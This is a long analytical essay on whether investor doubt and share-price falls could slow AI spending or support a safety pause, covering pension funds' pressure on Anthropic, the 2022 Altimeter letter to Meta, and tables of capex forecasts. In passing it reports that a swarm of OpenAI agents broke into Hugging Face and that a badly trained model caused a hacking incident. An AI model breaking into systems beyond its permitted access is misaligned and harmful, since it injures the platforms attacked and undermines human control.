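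Bondholders face the same problem. UAO Research (2026), which writes for large long-term investors, reports that companies linked to AI are on course to make up about 14% of the main US index of investment-grade corporate bonds. But existing models could still earn money during a pause in training, so investors would probably lose less than if customers stopped buying AI.

### The reply from owners of the whole market

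Investors call large pension funds universal owners because they hold shares and bonds from across the economy. Their members may depend on them for decades. If an AI catastrophe damaged thousands of companies at once, a fund could not protect itself by selling one developer's shares. Unlike someone who owns only AI companies, it would bear much of the loss if those companies harmed the rest of the economy.

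The office of New York City's comptroller, who oversees the city's pension funds, has applied this reasoning to climate change. In its *Comment Letter to the SEC*, the office said it must look after a 25-year-old teacher's pension for more than 50 years and that climate losses spread across the whole economy.

Suppose a temporary pause would permanently reduce the value of a pension fund's holdings by 3%, while an AI catastrophe would destroy half of them. On financial grounds alone, the fund should support the pause if it would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than 6 percentage points. An investor with everything in one AI developer might lose 20% from the pause and 100% in the catastrophe, and so would need a reduction of more than 20 points. The pension fund has a stronger financial reason to support a pause, but 6 points is still a large reduction to require. The fund would require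 less if its trustees also counted harm to members' lives, which a portfolio's value doesn't include.

On 15 October 2026, New York City Comptroller Mark Levine asked Anthropic to delay its share offering because of safety and security concerns, according to AFP's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026). Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reports that Levine wanted the company to resolve concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development before the offering.

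According to *Anthropic 拚 2 兆美元 IPO 紐約審計長警告 AI 風險* (方, 2026), the city's funds managed $330 billion, but their stake in Anthropic was worth only about $7 million. The funds would gain $7 million if that stake doubled, while an AI disaster that reduced the value of all their holdings by 1% would cost them $3.3 billion. About a 0.2% chance of such a disaster would cancel the gain. This comparison understates what the funds stand to gain from AI, since they almost certainly own shares in large technology companies too.

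Levine's stated reasons were partly those of an ordinary shareholder. One was that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could damage Anthropic's share price, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). Levine stressed weakened shareholder rights when repeating the warning on 2 November, according to البيان's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026). Levine also has reason to fear a sudden stop in AI investment. In Route Fifty's *AI is a ‘New York story’* (2026), Levine says that Wall Street has prospered partly by financing the AI boom, asks what would happen if the bubble burst, and urges the city to build up its reserves.

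SOC Investment Group went further. On 21 October it urged Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley, the banks managing Anthropic's offering, to postpone it. SOC acknowledges that AI may pose existential risks to society, but its work on AI concentrates on capital spending, profits and governance. Anthropic still sold its shares on 19 November. A postponement would have delayed the funding without requiring Anthropic to stop training models, and the company already had plenty of cash.

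Other large funds have mostly asked for better oversight, and none of the requests described here was for a pause in development. In May 2026 Levine, New York State's comptroller and the head of California's public employees' pension fund objected to SpaceX's planned governance structure, according to NYC Comptroller (2026). Together their funds held more than $1 trillion. In *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*, Nolan (2026) reports that Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed a campaign for Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. The fund's manager said in 2023 that companies should be able to explain how their AI systems were designed, trained and tested, according to *NY Common joins allocator push on company AI transparency* (2026).

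The funds' caution may come partly from their incentives. UAO Research cites the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst, who argue that index fund managers tend to do too little to press companies to change, and to defer to executives, because a manager pays the full cost of the effort while every other shareholder shares the benefit. UAO Research adds that this argument does not prove that every large owner behaves this way, and that private talks with companies do not appear in voting records.

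Funds may also find it harder to use shareholder proposals. US regulators are preparing to hand oversight of them to the states, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*, and investor advocates fear that states will compete to weaken the rules.

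## The case against tying a safety pause to investor doubt

Some people who want more caution about AI think skeptical investors make bad allies. A crash in AI shares might slow the companies down, but it might also convince the public that AI was a fad and that the people warning about it had fallen for it too.

### Credibility after a crash

In 2024 Todd predicted that people who had loudly urged caution might "look pretty dumb for a while" after a crash. Todd expected new policies to be harder to pass for some years because the issue would seem less urgent. Todd also feared that funding cuts and hostile press coverage would lower morale, leading to public quarrels that attracted more hostile coverage. Todd did not expect this reaction to be rational. If AI share prices halved, Todd's own view of how much effort the risks deserve would hardly change.

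A mild version of this happened in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and many users found it disappointing. Lichtenberg's *‘It’s almost tragic’* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had "totally screwed up" the release and said that smart people in a bubble "get overexcited about a kernel of truth". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, as saying that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, said much the same about the idea that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever humans can) was imminent. Both men belonged to a camp that already feared overregulation, so GPT-5 may have given them a new argument without changing their minds.

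The people they were criticising did not think they had lost the argument. Obsolete draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. They generally saw the talk of a bubble as a minor setback, though most had pushed their forecasts back slightly. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thought many people should be working on the problem even if AGI might take 30 years.

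In the autumn of 2026, by contrast, US stocks fell sharply. By 20 November the S&P 500 was about 10% below its October record and the Nasdaq had lost its gains for the year, according to Global Market News' *Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains. Anthropic Plunges 10%. Is the AI Trade Over?* (2026). The Nasdaq 100 fell more than 4% on 25 November, according to The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026). On 4 December, a report that Nvidia was delaying a quarterly filing and worries about OpenAI's revenue targets set off another sharp fall, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

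Predictions of dangerous AI continued as share prices fell. On 10 November the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, predicted that an AI system would match the employees of an AI laboratory at research during 2027 (Wennerberg, *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, 2026). Alarm within the industry had grown in September after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human extinction (Perrigo, *The AI Tipping Point*, 2026). *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, an EA Forum post, describes another cause of alarm. Its author had doubted that people would lose control of AI within a few years until a swarm of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

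This is weak evidence against Todd's prediction, because much of the alarm came before the sell-off, and Todd had in mind a bigger crash than a few bad weeks. But the cause of a fall probably matters. In 2025 the doubts followed a disappointing model, which made warnings about powerful AI look premature. In early November 2026 AI shares fell after Democratic election victories raised the possibility that governments would force pauses in data-centre construction, according to CNA's *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026). A fall caused by political caution is no reason to think AI is harmless, though it could still make advocates of a pause unpopular with people whose savings shrank.

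### Why a bubble can burst while AI stays important

Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued after GPT-5's release that the fate of AI investments was only loosely connected to the importance of AI. Investors can only put money into things like chips, data centres and particular companies, which can fail even if the technology succeeds. Leicht thinks the stock market overreacted to DeepSeek's R1, a cheap Chinese model, and underreacted to OpenAI's o-series, which showed that models could improve by using more computing power to answer each question.

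Some of the investments also depend on conflicting outcomes. The United Arab Emirates is building data centres to serve much of the world, while other governments want their own to avoid depending on anyone else. If investors put $100 billion into each plan and customers need only one, half the money is lost even if demand for AI is as high as forecast. Leicht sees a similar conflict between companies that develop models and those that sell products built on them, because a strong general model may make the specialised products unnecessary.

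AI companies also depend on governments for permits, favourable treatment under copyright law and large contracts. If officials hear that AI has disappointed, they may become less willing to help, which would give investors another reason to sell. A modest disappointment could therefore grow into a crash. Leicht is not sure this would happen, and thinks investors might instead move their money from one part of the AI industry to another.

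On this account, investor doubt is a poor reason for a pause. If a government restricts AI because the industry seems to be failing, it loses that reason when share prices recover, even though the models may be more capable by then. Leicht adds that safety policy lacks secure political support in the United States. Many on the right dislike regulation, and many on the left doubt Silicon Valley's predictions of rapid progress. A crash would give those on the left more reason to doubt them.

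### Whether a crash should change forecasts

Participants on the EA Forum argued in late 2025 about whether a crash should make people expect AGI later. One of them distinguished two effects. Money is an input to AI research, so a crash could delay AGI by making the research harder to fund. Investment may also be a sign of what is possible, in which case a crash would be evidence that AGI was further away than people thought.

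The participant gave the second effect little weight because a bubble could burst for many reasons unrelated to the technology, such as trouble in Taiwan's chip industry, limits on rare-earth metal exports, or one struggling company giving up. The participant added that anyone who treats a crash as evidence against AGI should also treat a boom as evidence for it, which few people hoping for a crash seem to want to do.

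Another contributor, who put the chance of AGI within a decade far below 0.05%, rejected this symmetry. If computers cannot play chess, AGI is not close, but it may still be decades away once they can. In the same way, AI that fails to make office workers more productive would be strong evidence against imminent AGI, while profitable office software would be only weak evidence for it. The contributor hoped that a crash would lead effective altruists to re-examine their beliefs, as many did after the 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was one of the movement's largest donors.

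A critic replied that the case for precautions depends only on AGI being likely enough, and that one outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability estimate was right. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 40% chance has not made a mistake if that candidate wins. A second critic thought a 10% chance of AGI within the decade would be enough to justify the movement's spending. Others answered that the size of the estimate still matters, because money for AI safety could have gone to preventing nuclear war or pandemics.

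Suppose someone gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, and thinks a crash has a 40% chance if AGI is coming and an 80% chance if it is not. After a crash, their estimate should fall to 33%. For it to fall to 1%, a crash would have to be 99 times as likely without AGI as with it, which is hard to believe of an industry whose shares are so volatile. Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022, as Todd noted, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in November of that year.

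The contributor's chess argument is strongest if the crash happens because customers find AI useless. If customers keep buying AI and the companies fail because they built too many data centres, the crash gives little reason to expect AGI to arrive later, except that there would be less money to develop it.

### Calling AI overhyped and dangerous

A campaign that uses investor doubt to win a safety pause has to tell investors that AI will disappoint, while persuading legislators that AI may soon be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. These messages are in tension, but whether they contradict each other depends on what the campaign means when it calls AI "overhyped".

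| What "overhyped" means | Can AI still be dangerous? |
|---|---|
| AI shares cost too much | Yes. A technology can change the world while competition keeps profits low |
| AI products cost more to run than they earn | Yes. A model that loses money can still help someone attack a computer network |
| AI models are unreliable | Yes. Their mistakes may be the danger |
| AI will not become much more capable | Partly. Today's harms remain, but warnings about superhuman AI lose their basis |

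Only the last meaning conflicts with warnings about superhuman AI, and the third can even support a pause. MIT Technology Review's *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ* (2026) describes the model behind the hacking incident that prompted the industry's calls for a slowdown as a defective product of failed training, not as too clever. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies' claims, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that governments have started using unreliable AI in war because people told them it was close to AGI, and that thousands or millions may die as a result.

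Marcus is nonetheless a difficult ally for people who fear superhuman AI, because he blames them for the hype. He also expects that, after these false alarms, nobody will listen when real AGI arrives. Richard Seymour goes further in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calling extinction warnings "criti-hype", criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. On this view, a company that says its product could kill everyone is also saying that the product deserves enormous investment. Seymour accepts that researchers such as Coxon are sincere, but thinks the risk has become their justification for building AI before less careful people do.

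Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption draws attention away from data centres and the military use of AI. The gap between activists worried about extinction and protesters against data centres can be wide. The audience laughed when Wennerberg asked, at a talk by Paris Marx, a left-wing critic of the technology industry, why the two groups had so little to do with each other.

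The division between the two groups is not complete. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, Futrelle (2026) urged readers to fear AI and regulate it aggressively. New York City's comptroller combined safety and shareholder rights in one campaign. The two groups can cooperate on a rule they both want, such as a limit on new data centres, without agreeing on why they want it.

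Investors who believe that AI will fail and people who believe that it may escape human control would have trouble agreeing on a rule. The investors need no treaty to stop AI and would probably be content with better financial disclosure, but people worried about control need rules that still apply when the industry is making money.

### Money for safety work

A crash would also reduce the wealth of people who fund AI safety research. In 2024 Todd believed that the foundation Good Ventures still had investments in Meta, and knew that other donors had stakes in Anthropic. Their other investments, especially cryptocurrency, would probably fall at the same time, so their capital might halve. A $1 billion foundation that gives away 5% a year would then cut its grants from $50 million to $25 million. Todd expected less damage than in 2023, after FTX collapsed, but enough that safety organisations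 should plan for it.

Some donors deliberately hold AI shares, a strategy called mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise and the donors have more money when they think it is most needed, while if AI stalls, they have less money but more time. This strategy partly answers Todd's worry, though it works badly if share prices collapse while the models keep improving. Anthropic's shares fell about 10% on their second day of trading, according to Global Market News, without any sign that its models had become less capable. Donors who had held the stock for years almost certainly still had large gains.

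A reader of Todd's essay raised a different objection to these holdings. Donors who own AI shares lose money if a pause succeeds, which may make them less willing to fund a campaign for one, so the reader wanted them to sell. Todd replied that selling would help only a little with the problems after a crash, because safety advocates would still look like alarmists and most other investments would fall too.

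Safety teams inside the companies could also suffer. Suppose a developer has 900 researchers making models more capable and 100 making them safer. It could save about the same amount of money by dismissing a tenth of each group or by dismissing the whole safety team. The first option would preserve the balance between the groups and might slow progress, while the second would let the more dangerous work continue at full speed. A company short of cash has a reason to prefer the second, since it could sell a more capable model sooner.

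A company also has reasons to keep its safety team, because a serious incident could drive away customers and bring lawsuits. Plentiful money has not guaranteed safety either, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a boom, months before the autumn sell-off. As *Finance and AI Timelines* predicted, companies may also move staff from research to products, which would delay the most capable models. Leicht interpreted GPT-5 as an early move in this direction, because OpenAI had given the name to a product improvement rather than a leap in capability.

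Financial pressure could also push companies towards military work. *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, predicts that companies short of money would lay off skilled staff, raise prices and seek more defence contracts. Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI all won Pentagon contracts in the summer of 2025. A developer that relied on such contracts would depend less on shareholders, and the government would have a stronger reason to oppose a pause.

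### An advantage for China

Chatham House focuses mainly on how a crash could help China. Chinese developers draw on state investment and subsidies as well as private money, and many offer small, cheap models that anyone can adapt. If American companies retreated to wealthy customers and government contracts, Chinese developers could win customers in much of the rest of the world, as Chinese makers of mobile phones and solar panels did. Countries that built Chinese AI into their infrastructure would find it expensive to switch, and might expose themselves to spying or hidden ways of shutting their systems down.

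The analysis assumes that language models have plateaued and that American companies can therefore no longer justify their costs by promising better models. Models kept improving rapidly in 2026, which makes a crash for that reason less likely. If share prices collapsed for another reason, American developers might still have much better models to sell.

The scenario is also mostly about who supplies the world's everyday AI, a market China could win without training the most capable models. Losing that market would matter a great deal to someone worried about spying. But if the worry is losing control of superhuman AI, it matters more whether Chinese developers would reach the frontier sooner, and a fall in American share prices would not by itself give those developers more chips or better researchers.

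Any slowdown limited to the United States has this problem, whatever its cause. But a government that plans a pause can ask China for something in return, such as inspections or a matching limit. After a crash, American companies would already be slowing down, so China would have less reason to offer anything.

### Leicht's advice to keep quiet

Leicht doubts that safety advocates can protect themselves by hedging now. Many of them made careful predictions, for example that AI would transform the economy but not necessarily become superintelligent. Policymakers never absorbed these distinctions, and explaining them after a crash would only remind people of the bolder claims. Leicht thinks Altman tried to protect his reputation by talking about a bubble, and that policymakers saw through it. Leicht advises people who had staked their credibility on rapid growth to "do nothing", keep a low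 profile and return when interest in AI revives.

Todd preferred to prepare for a crash publicly. He thought it helpful to have said on record that one was possible, and he wanted to be more careful about promoting AI's short-term capabilities so that the case for safety would not seem to depend on them. That seems the better course for someone like Russell, whose argument never relied on AGI arriving soon. If politicians used the months after a crash to write new rules, silence would also leave groups with other priorities to shape them.

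Leicht does see one possible benefit in a small crash, since it could separate AI policy from the success of commercial products, provided that serious people kept their credibility. Developers may use some of the most worrying systems internally and never sell them, and share prices and product launches reveal little about such systems.

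## What happened at Meta after the 2022 Altimeter letter

These arguments matter little unless investors can change what a company spends, and Meta is the best-known test of whether they can. In October 2022, Altimeter, an investor in Meta, publicly told the company to spend less. Within four months, Meta had laid off thousands of people and lowered its data centre budget. But it kept increasing spending on the project Altimeter most wanted to shrink, and by 2026 its capex was on course to be five times its 2023 level.

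### The letter

On 24 October 2022 Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, published an open letter to Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's board. Altimeter held about 0.1% of Meta's shares, according to Deccan Herald. Meta's share price had fallen 63% since January, about twice as much as the Nasdaq 100, according to BNN Bloomberg. Gerstner thought Meta had "too many people, too many ideas, too little urgency", and had lost investors' confidence while increasing its spending.

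Gerstner asked Meta to cut staff costs by at least 20%, reduce capex by at least $5 billion, to $25 billion a year, and invest no more than $5 billion a year in the metaverse. Meta's Reality Labs division was building the metaverse, Zuckerberg's plan for virtual worlds that people would enter through headsets. *Less metaverse and more layoffs* (Botros, 2022) reports that Meta had said the project might take 10 to 15 years to show results. Gerstner put its total cost above $100 billion and called it "super-sized and terrifying, even by Silicon Valley standards".

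Fox Business' *Meta investor urges company to slash headcount, slow metaverse spending* reports that he called AI "a globally scarce resource" that was already improving Meta's services for users and advertisers. He also expected it to lead to new products. Payment Expert's *Time to get fit* (2022) quotes his argument that if Meta spent only $1–2 billion a year on the metaverse, investors could "focus on the core business and the breakthroughs in AI". He wanted Meta to cut capex but keep investing in AI, though most of Meta's capex pays for data centres and servers, which AI needs.

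Gerstner ended the letter politely, writing, "We don't have any demands". He could not have enforced any, because Meta's founder held a majority of the votes.

### Would the plan have produced $40 billion?

Gerstner expected his three steps to double Meta's free cash flow to $40 billion a year. The table tests this twice, first with the round figures in press reports of the letter and then with Meta's actual 2022 results, published three months after the letter. The second test treats the operating loss at Reality Labs as the amount Meta invested in the metaverse. Amounts are in billions of dollars except in the last row.

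| | Figures in the letter | Meta's 2022 results |
|---|---|---|
| Free cash flow before any cuts | 20 | 18.4 |
| Saving from capex of $25 billion | 5 | 7.0 |
| Saving from a $5 billion metaverse budget | 5 | 8.7 |
| Staff savings still needed to reach $40 billion | 10 | 5.8 |
| Saving needed for each job cut | $570,000 | $330,000 |

The last row assumes that Meta would cut 20% of its 87,314 jobs, or about 17,500. On the letter's figures, each job cut would have to save $570,000 a year in cash, which is implausibly high. Meta also paid employees partly in shares, worth almost $140,000 per person in 2022, and granting fewer shares saves no cash directly. The required saving depends heavily on the starting figure for metaverse spending, which Quartz gave as $10–15 billion a year. At $15 billion, it would fall to about $290,000 per job.

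Meta's actual results make the plan look better, but still optimistic. Laying off someone at Reality Labs would count towards both the staff target and the metaverse target, but Meta would save the money only once. Lower costs would also raise taxable profits. At Meta's 2022 tax rate of 19%, the operating savings in the second column would add about $2.8 billion to its tax bill, leaving free cash flow at $37 billion or less. That would still have been about double the 2022 figure and close to the $38.4 billion Meta generated in 2021.

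### The next four months

Meta published its third-quarter results two days after the letter. Revenue had fallen 4% from a year earlier, net income had fallen 52%, and free cash flow had fallen from $9.5 billion to $173 million.

Meta (2022) expected capex to rise to $34–39 billion in 2023 and attributed almost all of the increase to AI. Its finance chief, David Wehner, told analysts the same, according to CFO Dive. Meta also expected Reality Labs to lose significantly more money and total headcount to stay roughly flat until the end of 2023. All of this ran against Gerstner's advice, but Meta had probably prepared most of the forecast before seeing the letter.

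Meta's share price fell by about a quarter on 27 October 2022, the day after the company reported its third-quarter results. On 9 November Zuckerberg announced about 11,000 layoffs, or 13% of the workforce. Meta also lowered the top of its forecast range for 2023 capital spending to $37 billion.

Meta (2023) made the larger change on 1 February 2023, when it cut its capex range to $30–33 billion. It had cancelled several data-centre projects, at a cost of $1.34 billion in abandoned assets, and was switching to a cheaper design that could handle both AI and other work. It also cut its forecast for total 2023 expenses to $89–95 billion, from $96–101 billion in October. Zuckerberg named 2023 the "Year of Efficiency", and Meta authorised another $40 billion of share buybacks. The shares rose 17% in after-hours trading, according to AlphaStreet.

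In March Zuckerberg announced another 10,000 job cuts. By the end of 2023 the share price had almost tripled in a year.

Meta bought back less stock than its announcement suggested. It spent $20.0 billion on its own shares in 2023, down from $27.9 billion in 2022 and less than half of the $44.8 billion it spent in 2021.

### What Gerstner asked for and what Meta did

| Altimeter's request | Before the cuts | 2023 | Latest figures |
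|---|---|---|---|
| Cut staff costs by at least 20% | 87,314 employees in September 2022 | 67,317 employees in December, down 23% | 75,472 employees in June 2026, including about 8,000 whose jobs Meta was cutting |
| Cut capex to $25 billion | $32.0 billion in 2022 | $28.1 billion | $135–145 billion forecast for 2026 |
| Invest no more than $5 billion a year in the metaverse | Reality Labs lost $13.7 billion in 2022 | Reality Labs lost $16.1 billion | Loss of $18–19 billion forecast for 2026 |
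| Raise free cash flow to $40 billion | $18.4 billion in 2022 | $43.0 billion | −$2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 |

Meta cut more jobs than Gerstner had suggested, although headcount is only a rough guide to staff costs. It cut capex from its actual 2022 level by about half the amount needed to reach $25 billion. It ignored his proposed limit on metaverse spending, but its free cash flow still beat his target in the first year.

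Much of Meta's recovery came from a stronger business. Free cash flow rose by $24.6 billion in 2023. Only $3.9 billion of that came from lower capex, and the other $20.6 billion came from operations, because Meta had more revenue and fewer employees to pay. An analysis quoted in Stratechery's *Meta’s AI Abundance* put the 2023 revenue of Meta's apps at about $134 billion, roughly a sixth more than in 2022. It also found that Meta's operating margin, excluding restructuring costs, had risen by almost 11 percentage points in a year to nearly 44%. If revenue had kept falling, the same job cuts would have produced a much smaller recovery.

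### Reality Labs and AI after the cuts

Meta's annual results show that its metaverse losses grew every year until 2025, while capex dipped once and then rose steeply. The 2026 figures are the company's forecasts.

| Year | Operating loss at Reality Labs | Capex |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $10.2 billion | $19.2 billion |
| 2022 | $13.7 billion | $32.0 billion |
| 2023 | $16.1 billion | $28.1 billion |
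| 2024 | $17.7 billion | $39.2 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion | $72.2 billion |
| 2026 | $18–19 billion | $135–145 billion |

Reality Labs' total losses were approaching $88 billion by mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026). The losses include spending on AI glasses as well as virtual worlds, and investors may value the glasses more than headsets.

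Meta began to shrink the division in January 2026, when it laid off about 1,500 people, roughly a tenth of the division's staff. In October Zuckerberg said that Meta would release new virtual-reality devices only when it had "major breakthroughs" (Output Lag, *Meta Quest headset sales are down*, 2026). Meta expects the loss to fall to about $15 billion in 2027 (杨, *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, 2026), which would still be three times Gerstner's limit.

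Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reports that Meta planned to move investment out of Reality Labs to help fund its AI work. So the metaverse project lost part of its budget about three years after investor complaints peaked, once AI had become a higher priority for Zuckerberg.

Meta's 2023 savings also gave it more room to spend on AI, because it did not pay all of them out. Its cash and securities grew by $24.7 billion that year, to $65.4 billion. Its capex in 2025 was more than two and a half times the 2023 figure.

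By 2026 Meta needed other sources of money. It bought back $22.9 billion of shares in the first half of 2025 and none in the first half of 2026. It raised $24.9 billion of new debt in the second quarter, which took its long-term debt to $83.7 billion, up from $9.9 billion at the end of 2022 (Meta, 2026). In May it announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs. In October it announced a new class of non-voting shares, which would let it raise money for AI without weakening Zuckerberg's control (Hoffman, 2026, *Meta’s new class of nonvoting stock lets Zuckerberg fund AI*).

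If Meta had held Reality Labs' losses to $5 billion a year from 2023, as Gerstner asked, it would have saved about $52 billion before tax by the end of 2026, enough to pay for more than four months of its 2026 capex. Some of that money might have gone to shareholders through buybacks. But Zuckerberg wanted to build AI and Gerstner wanted him to invest in it, so Meta would probably have spent a good part of the savings on AI, and a successful campaign against the metaverse would have made its AI programme larger.

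### How much credit the letter deserves

Meta had started cutting costs before Gerstner's letter. In May 2022 it said it would stop or slow hiring for most mid-level and senior jobs, and it later gave up some office space, according to Fox Business. Botros reported on the day of the letter that Meta was already considering layoffs that could affect 15% of its workforce. Meta announced 11,000 layoffs, 13% of its workforce, 16 days after the letter, and few companies could plan cuts that large from scratch in that time.

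Meta also had ordinary business reasons to make cuts. Its revenue fell in the second quarter of 2022 for the first time since it had gone public, and fell faster in the third. Its headcount had grown by 28% in a year. This combination would have worried the board even without Altimeter's letter. Amazon and Microsoft together announced about 28,000 job cuts in January 2023 with no public letter from Altimeter, which suggests that much of the pressure came from conditions across the industry.

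Rising interest rates were one of those conditions. The US central bank had raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 3% by the time of the letter, and Gerstner argued that "the cost of capital has radically changed", according to Tech.co's *Meta Investor Slams Zuckerberg, Pushes to Reduce Staff Costs by 20%*. Higher rates most hurt projects with distant payoffs. A payoff of $100 billion in ten years is worth $51 billion today at a discount rate of 7%, but only $39 billion at 10%. This helps to explain why investors turned against the metaverse when they did, but not Meta's choices, because a company responding mainly to interest rates would have cut the project with the most distant payoff first.

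The fall in the share price after the October results may have had more influence than the letter. On 26 October Meta still expected its headcount to be flat through 2023, but two weeks later it announced the layoffs. Either it had not decided in October or it changed its plans after the shares lost a quarter of their value. But the letter and the fall came only three days apart and reflected the same complaint, so nobody outside the company can separate their effects with much confidence.

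The metaverse is the most useful test of Gerstner's influence. Meta might have cut staff and capex without him because it had other reasons to do both. It had little other reason to cap metaverse spending at $5 billion, because Zuckerberg believed in the project. If the letter had given investors any real power over him, it should have shown in that spending, but Meta's loss on the metaverse rose by $2.4 billion the next year.

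The letter probably sped up cuts that Meta was already considering, but there is no good evidence that it caused them. It gave unhappy shareholders a short list of requests to repeat, and it may have made the layoffs easier for Zuckerberg to defend or somewhat deeper than he had planned.

### What this implies for pressure to pause AI

Meta's capex cut is the most encouraging part of the case for someone hoping that investors will slow AI. In October 2022 Meta planned to spend about $36.5 billion in 2023 (the midpoint of its range) and attributed nearly all the growth to AI. It spent $28.1 billion, or 23% less. Some of the difference came from the cheaper design, which would have let Meta build similar capacity, but it also cancelled data centres. Weak revenue and a collapsing share price therefore seem to have delayed some AI infrastructure, even though shareholders could not remove Meta's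 founder.

Meta's capex reached $39.2 billion in 2024, slightly above the top of the range that had alarmed investors two years earlier, so the cut postponed the planned level of spending by about a year. Meta's AI research continued throughout, and the company released the first of its Llama language models in February 2023, the same month it lowered the capex forecast. Meta had set no condition for resuming the planned spending, and it did so as soon as it could afford to.

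Investors would also find it much harder to get Meta to cut spending on AI than on the metaverse. Reality Labs had revenue of $2.2 billion in 2022 and few defenders among shareholders, but Zuckerberg still increased its losses by 40% over the next three years. AI already improves the advertising that produces nearly all of Meta's revenue, and investors like Gerstner have asked for more of it. Some investors have since lost patience with its cost. Morningstar's *Meta Earnings* says investors are again doubting Meta's use of capital, this time for AI, after the "scarring" experience of Reality Labs. But even these investors mostly want evidence of a return.

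Meta's free cash flow was weak in the third quarters of both 2022 and 2026, at $173 million and −$2.1 billion respectively. The 2022 result helped to cut the share price by a quarter. After the 2026 result, the shares rose by more than 5% in after-hours trading, according to Gerut. Revenue had fallen by 4% in the 2022 quarter and grown by 26% in the 2026 quarter. Shareholders seem willing to let Meta spend all its cash on AI while sales are growing this fast, so pressure like that of 2022 would probably return only if AI stopped helping Meta to grow.

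## Whether share-price falls since 2024 have reduced AI spending

Meta cut its capex a few months after its share price collapsed in 2022, but investors have not brought about a comparable cut since. Meta and Alphabet have each lost more than a tenth of their market value in a single day over AI spending, then kept or raised their budgets. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast twice in 2026, but the first reduction came from an accounting change and the second from late deliveries. Lenders and buyers of new shares may have more influence, because by late 2026 most of the biggest spenders were using more cash than their operations brought in.

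### Capex forecasts before and after the falls

Large technology companies usually update their capex forecasts when they publish quarterly results. The table shows how share prices moved after ten events and what happened to the forecasts next. Most of the 2026 figures come from CFO Dive, D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026), Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026) and NTB's *Apple stupte mens Amazon klatret på Wall Street*, a Norwegian news agency report. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

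| Event | Old forecast | New forecast | Share price | Next forecast or change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2024 | 30–37 | 35–40 | −11% | Raised to 37–40 |
| DeepSeek shock, January 2025 (Meta's forecast) | 60–65 | No announcement that day | Nvidia −17% | Raised to 64–72 |
| Meta, October 2025 | 66–72 | 70–72 | −11% | 115–135 for 2026 |
| Amazon, February 2026 | 128 spent in 2025 | 200 | −6% | Raised to 220 |
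| Alphabet, July 2026 | 180–190 | 195–205 | −7% | Still up to 205 |
| Microsoft, July 2026 | 190 | 175 | +15.5% | Lowered to 170 |
| Amazon, July 2026 | 200 | 220 | +15.3% | Still 220 |
| Alphabet, October 2026 | 195–205 | Up to 205 | −12% | None yet |
| Microsoft, October 2026 | 175 | 170 | −4.7% over a week | None yet |
| Amazon, October 2026 | 220 | 220 | −1.4% | None yet |

Companies have issued new spending forecasts since five of the falls. Four of these forecasts were higher, Alphabet's was unchanged at the top of its range, and none was lower. Only Microsoft has lowered a forecast, and it did so again three months after the largest share-price rise in the table.

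Meta's shares fell again in July 2026, by nearly 8%, because investors questioned its AI spending, NTB reported. The company still raised its spending forecast for the year from $115–135 billion in January to $135–145 billion by October.

These are a few well-known episodes, and they cannot show what the companies would have spent if their share prices had held up. Alphabet, for example, might have spent $230 billion. The most recent forecasts are also a weak test, since by late October a company has only two months left to change its spending for the year. A company that wanted to please shareholders would find it easier to hold back in its plans for 2027, and companies will announce most of those plans with their results early that year.

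### Other news on the same days

Share prices moved for several reasons on these days. In April 2024, Meta also gave a revenue forecast slightly below what analysts expected, and Zuckerberg warned that new AI products would take years to make money. In October 2025, a one-time tax charge of about $16 billion wiped out most of Meta's quarterly profit. Meta raised the midpoint of its 2025 capex forecast by only $2 billion that day, but its warning that spending would grow by more in 2026 than in 2025 probably worried investors more. Amazon's February 2026 announcement came with a disappointing profit forecast.

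On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost about $590 billion in market value after DeepSeek released R1, a model it said had cost little to train. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. But a week later Alphabet forecast capital expenditure of $75 billion for 2025, and it eventually spent $91.4 billion.

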